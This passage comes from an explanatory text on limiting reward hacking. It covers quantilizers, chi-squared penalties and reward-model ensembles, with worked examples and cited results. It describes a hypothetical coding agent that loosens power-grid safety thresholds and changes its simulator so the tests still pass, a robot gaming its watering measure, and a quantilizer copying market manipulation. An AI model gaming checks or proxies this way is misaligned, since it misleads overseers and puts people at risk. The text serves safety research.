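The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the paper did not test it. With β = 0.2, d = 5 and four rounds, the gain would be about 1.4. If the proxy had applied a rule about length too broadly, labels on long answers should correct that rule, and the answers selected in later rounds should no longer be too long. If the errors were scattered, retraining would remove the ones already found, but the next search would find new ones in outputs with nothing obvious in common.

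## Limiting the harm when the boundary is unknown

A developer who cannot find the boundary may still have a long record of acceptable behaviour from before optimization, and several methods limit how far an optimized system can depart from it. These methods work wherever the boundary lies, but they depend on other assumptions, usually about how safe the base distribution is, and they give up some of the gain from optimizing.

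### Picking at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit of this kind called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a system that ranks the options in the base distribution by M and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions open to a person, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. With that base distribution, the system imitates people when q = 1. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions people might take.

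Suppose a person takes action a with probability D(a). The quantilizer takes it with probability D(a)/q if the action belongs to the top fraction, and never takes it otherwise. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Let h(a) be the harm from action a, which is zero or positive, and let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of taking it. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a)

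The last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. These bounds do not depend on the value of M at which the harm begins.

The argument also covers a finite search. If a search draws 1,000 options and returns one of the ten highest-scoring at random, each draw has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being returned. Expected harm is therefore at most 1,000/10 = 100 times that of a single draw. Best-of-1,000 always returns the top option, so its limit is 1,000 times.

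In the threshold example, where G equals M up to 4 and M minus 10 above it, the harm is the 10-unit drop.

| Fraction q | Expected M | Chance of an M above 4 | Expected G | G guaranteed after 10,000 clean draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.03% | 1.75 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.3% | 2.63 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 3.2% | 3.05 | 0.4 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 32% | 0.79 | −6.0 |

Expected G peaks at about 3.05 near q = 0.0011. This is slightly higher than the best-of-n peak of 2.9 because a quantilizer gets a higher M for the same limit on harm. According to MIRI, Taylor proves that no other strategy with that limit does better.

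A developer who doesn't know the boundary cannot calculate this peak, but can calculate the guarantee in the last column. Suppose the developer judges 10,000 draws, finds no drop, and knows that no option's G can fall short of its M by more than 10. With 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3 options in 10,000 fall short, so the expected harm of the base distribution is at most 0.003. The guarantee is expected M minus 0.003/q, except in the last row, where 0.003/q exceeds the 10-unit limit on harm and 10 is subtracted instead. The guarantee is highest near q = 0.01. Expected G at that q is about 0.4 units below the true peak, whereas a best-of-100,000 search would have an expected G of −5.2.

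The calculation depends on the 10-unit limit on harm. If a rare option could do unlimited harm, no clean sample of any size would put an upper limit on the expected harm of the base distribution.

The limit also fails if the base distribution contains large benefits that the measure misses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the goal as G = M + I, where I is everything that M leaves out. Suppose I is +1 for the bottom 99 per cent of options and −99 for the top 1 per cent. The average I is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets −99 every time. If I never exceeds c and averages at least −k in the base distribution, the guarantee is

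expected G ≥ expected M − k/q − c(1/q − 1)

Carey proves that if I has a lower limit but no upper limit, either full optimization or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If I has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. In one task, the measure was how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and the goal was to stay up and move forward. In another, the measure was how far right a car was, and the goal was to reach the finish quickly. In the third, a pinball game, the measure was the score, and the goal was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

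Quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the measure in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Only the pinball task met the conditions for the guarantee. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but these were neural networks trained on a limited set of recordings. The pinball task had 380 recordings, so the best tenth contained only 38.

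Long tasks weaken the limit further. If an agent makes ten decisions in a row and quantilizes each with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. Quantilizing whole ten-step plans would keep the factor at 10, but the agent would have to rank complete plans in advance. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

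### Penalties for leaving the base distribution

A penalty is a softer limit than a quantilizer, because the system may move further from the base distribution if M rises enough to outweigh the penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calculates how large the penalty must be to prevent a loss of G. It starts from a *base policy*, a rule the designer already considers reasonable for choosing actions, such as a model of ordinary human driving. M is a *correlated proxy* if its correlation r with G is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere M and G may differ by any amount. *Correlated Proxies* counts a policy as reward hacking only if its G is lower than the base policy's.

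Let ΔM and ΔG be the changes in average M and G from the base policy to the new one, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔG ≥ (1/r) × (ΔM − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies. Each combination of state and action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy visits it divided by how often the base policy does. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

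The proof splits the standardized measure into r times the standardized goal and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that a change of policy can move the remainder's average by at most the square root of the product of this variance and χ². Even if all of that movement inflates M without helping G, the rest of ΔM must come from a real improvement in G.

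The right-hand side of the inequality gives the designer something to maximize without observing G. It is zero for the base policy itself, so the policy that maximizes it cannot do worse than the base policy. In practice the designer maximizes

average M − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of M under the base policy. With r = 0.5 the factor √(1 − r²) is 0.87, and with r = 0.99 it is 0.14, so a more reliable measure needs a smaller penalty.

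For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. With the threshold example's correlation of 0.9984, the inequality guarantees a G of at least about 2.1 at q = 0.01 (the true value is 2.63), 1.6 at q = 0.001 (true value 3.05) and −1.7 at q = 0.0001 (true value 0.79). The guaranteed values are below the true ones, but they turn negative at roughly the right strength of optimization, and calculating them doesn't require knowing the boundary.

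The boundary affects the correlation r. If a developer's sample contains no option above 4, M and G match perfectly in the sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero. A sample of 10,000 has a 73 per cent chance of containing no such option. The theorem is correct for the true correlation, so a developer whose sample has no options above 4 must assume a correlation below 1.

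The theorem also doesn't cover behaviour that the base policy never shows. For such behaviour, the ratio in χ² has zero in its denominator, so Laidlaw and colleagues restrict the theorem to policies that do only what the base policy sometimes does. In the two-route example, if the base policy has always taken the ordinary route, an infinite penalty keeps the agent off the second route, even if taking it would have helped. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases that the theorem does cover, in which some policy would raise both M and G but the guarantee never rises above zero.

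### Why the choice of penalty matters

Developers of language models usually penalize KL divergence instead. Both divergences average a function of the ratio between each output's new and old probabilities, but KL uses the logarithm of that ratio. An output that becomes a million times as likely contributes about 14 to the KL average and about a million to the chi-squared average, both weighted by how often the new model produces it.

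KL divergence and chi-squared divergence differ greatly for rare, extreme outputs. In one of Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed examples, the KL divergence is only 0.00014 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 25 million.

The threshold example shows a milder version of this. At a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, the shifted bell curve makes options above 4 about 9,000 times as common, so its expected G is only 0.6. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence can make an option at most 365 times as common. Its expected M is lower, 3.1 instead of 3.4, but its expected G is about 3.0.

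The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. The usual penalty compares the two policies' probabilities for each action in a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the policies reach each combination of state and action, because small changes in action can add up. In their glucose environment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy by the usual comparison, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities alone, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalized score while lowering G. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, but not for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

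To test the method, Laidlaw and colleagues reused the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators from Pan and colleagues. In the glucose task, the measure emphasizes the cost of insulin and the goal is the patient's health. They added a chatbot, with a small reward model as M and a larger one as G, and a simple game in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can raise its measure by standing in a sprinkler, because every tomato appears watered from there. The table gives the median G over five training runs, with traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

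| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained directly on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

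Every agent trained without a penalty performed far worse than its base policy. Agents trained with the chi-squared penalty outperformed the base policy in every task, while those trained with the usual KL penalty barely improved on it in the COVID and glucose tasks. For the chatbot, chi-squared was only slightly better than KL, and the KL results varied more between runs.

These results use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength requires measuring G. A developer who cannot measure G would probably choose a worse strength, although the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. The method is also harder to run, because the developer has to train a second network to estimate how often the two policies reach each state.

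Gao and colleagues found less benefit from a KL penalty in their reward-model experiments. The penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no higher than without it. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early, and a developer still had to decide when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop, but using it requires a limit on the angle between M and G.

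### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. A developer can use the lowest score in the group, or subtract a multiple of the spread from the average. Suppose five models score an ordinary answer between 1.8 and 2.2, with an average of 2, and score a strange, very long answer 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1. The long answer has the higher average, 3 to 2, but the ordinary answer ranks first if the developer uses the lowest score, 1.8 to −1.

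Using several models helps only when the training data don't determine the score of an unusual output and the models extrapolate differently. In the threshold example, five models trained on options below 4 would all learn G = M and give an option at 5 the same wrong score, and their agreement would make that score look safe.

Shared errors quickly cancel the benefit of using more models. If each of five models overrates one output in 1,000, and the errors are independent, all five overrate the same output once in 10¹⁵ cases. But suppose a tenth of each model's errors come from a bias in the labels all five learned from, such as one favoring confident answers. All five then overrate the same outputs, about one in 10,000, and a search over a few tens of thousands of draws will probably find one. Adding more models trained on the same labels would not lower that rate.

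Using different training data and different kinds of model should make shared errors less common, but models trained on labels from the same people can still make the same mistakes. When the models do disagree, cautious scoring marks down every unfamiliar output, including the good ones.

### Limits on capability

Combining any number of reward models still produces one fixed score. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when a very capable agent maximizes such a score. Their example is a coding agent that manages a power grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.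 An incompetent agent would be less likely to create this risk, because it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

In the model used by Marklund and colleagues, the measure M depends only on outcomes and stays fixed. The agent learns how its environment works and then picks the policy with the highest expected M. They compare the result with two baselines. The first is the best a policy can do when chosen without any information about the environment or the goal, like a robot with untrained controls that falls over and stays down. The second is what a capable agent achieves by maximizing a measure unrelated to the goal. They expect the second to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to serve that unrelated measure. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold V, which lies between the two baselines.

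Their main theorem sets a minimum for how much information about G the measure must contain if the agent is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ d/p

Here p is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. The quantity d is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V and another that lands heads with a probability slightly above the average G from the unrelated measure.

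If V = 0.5 and the second coin lands heads one time in 1,000, d is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the measure must contain at least 4 billion bits about the goal. A comparison between two answers gives at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons, 40,000 times as many as Gao and colleagues used to train their proxies. We divide by p because most good outcomes are out of reach in any given environment, so the measure has to identify a great many of them so that some are within reach.

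The theorem assumes that the goal's values for different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. This is a severe assumption, since people who dislike a blackout on Monday also dislike one on Tuesday. A second theorem allows outcomes in the same group to share a value, but it still assumes that the groups are independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the information required can be just as large in that case. Real preferences are connected in many more ways, and a reward model that used those connections to generalize would need far less information than the theorem implies. The theorem also assumes that the goal is independent of which outcomes are achievable.

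Marklund and colleagues then prove that a weaker optimizer can do better. They give the agent a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. For any limit on information, however small, some measure and some strength of optimization achieve a higher expected value on the goal than the uninformed baseline. This further requires only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

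They call this "Goldilocks' Law", and the shifted bell curve in the threshold example follows the same pattern. But the theorem only shows that a good combination exists. It does not specify how strong the optimization should be or how large the gain is, and the combination may require a different measure from the one the designer has.

### What caution costs

All these methods avoid unfamiliar behaviour whether it is good or bad. If the base distribution would produce a new treatment for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would propose it at most once in 10 million. The same drawback appeared in the COVID results, where the chi-squared penalty achieved only about 11 per cent of the improvement from training directly on G, compared with 84 per cent in the traffic task.

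Whether to use a quantilizer instead of a large search depends on how likely the new region is to be bad, and how bad it could be. Suppose that G either drops or rises by 10 when M passes 4, and nobody knows which. A best-of-100,000 search has an expected G of −5.2 in the bad case and about 14 in the good one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected G of about 2.6 in the bad case and 2.7 in the good one. The large search therefore has the higher expected G unless the chance of the bad case is above 59 per cent. If the drop would be 100 instead of 10, the quantilizer does better on average even when the chance of the bad case is only 11 per cent.

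The objection is therefore strong when a developer can tolerate the possible mistakes, but weak when the possible loss is far larger than the possible gain. A developer can also recover some of the lost gains by moving in stages. At q = 0.01, about 0.3 per cent of a quantilizer's outputs lie above 4, so 1,000 outputs have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one, compared with 3 per cent for 1,000 draws from the base distribution. If the new region proves good, the developer can lower q. Marklund and colleagues similarly suggest updating the measure while the agent works, through feedback from the designer and questions about outcomes that the agent is unsure of. Both approaches work only if early mistakes are small enough to correct.

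The other common objection is that someone has to supply a safe base distribution. A quantilizer that trades shares could use the behaviour of human traders as its base distribution. But if 1 in 100 traders manipulates the market, and manipulation is the most profitable thing any of them does, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would manipulate the market every time. Its expected harm would be 100 times that of the traders, the most the bound allows. Safe behaviour can also become harmful when many copies of a system do it at once. For example, a million identical orders can crash a share price that one order would barely move.

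Records of an AI's own earlier behaviour become a less safe basis for limiting it as the AI approaches a switch of strategy. In the two-route example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can use past choices by the inconsistent version of the agent to limit an agent with a capability of 10, for which the harmful route scores highest. With records from a capability of 5, when the agent took the harmful route once in 5,800 runs, the quantilizer takes that route 1.7 per cent of the time, and expected G is 8.9. With records from a capability of 6, it takes the harmful route 58 per cent of the time, and expected G falls to 0.9.
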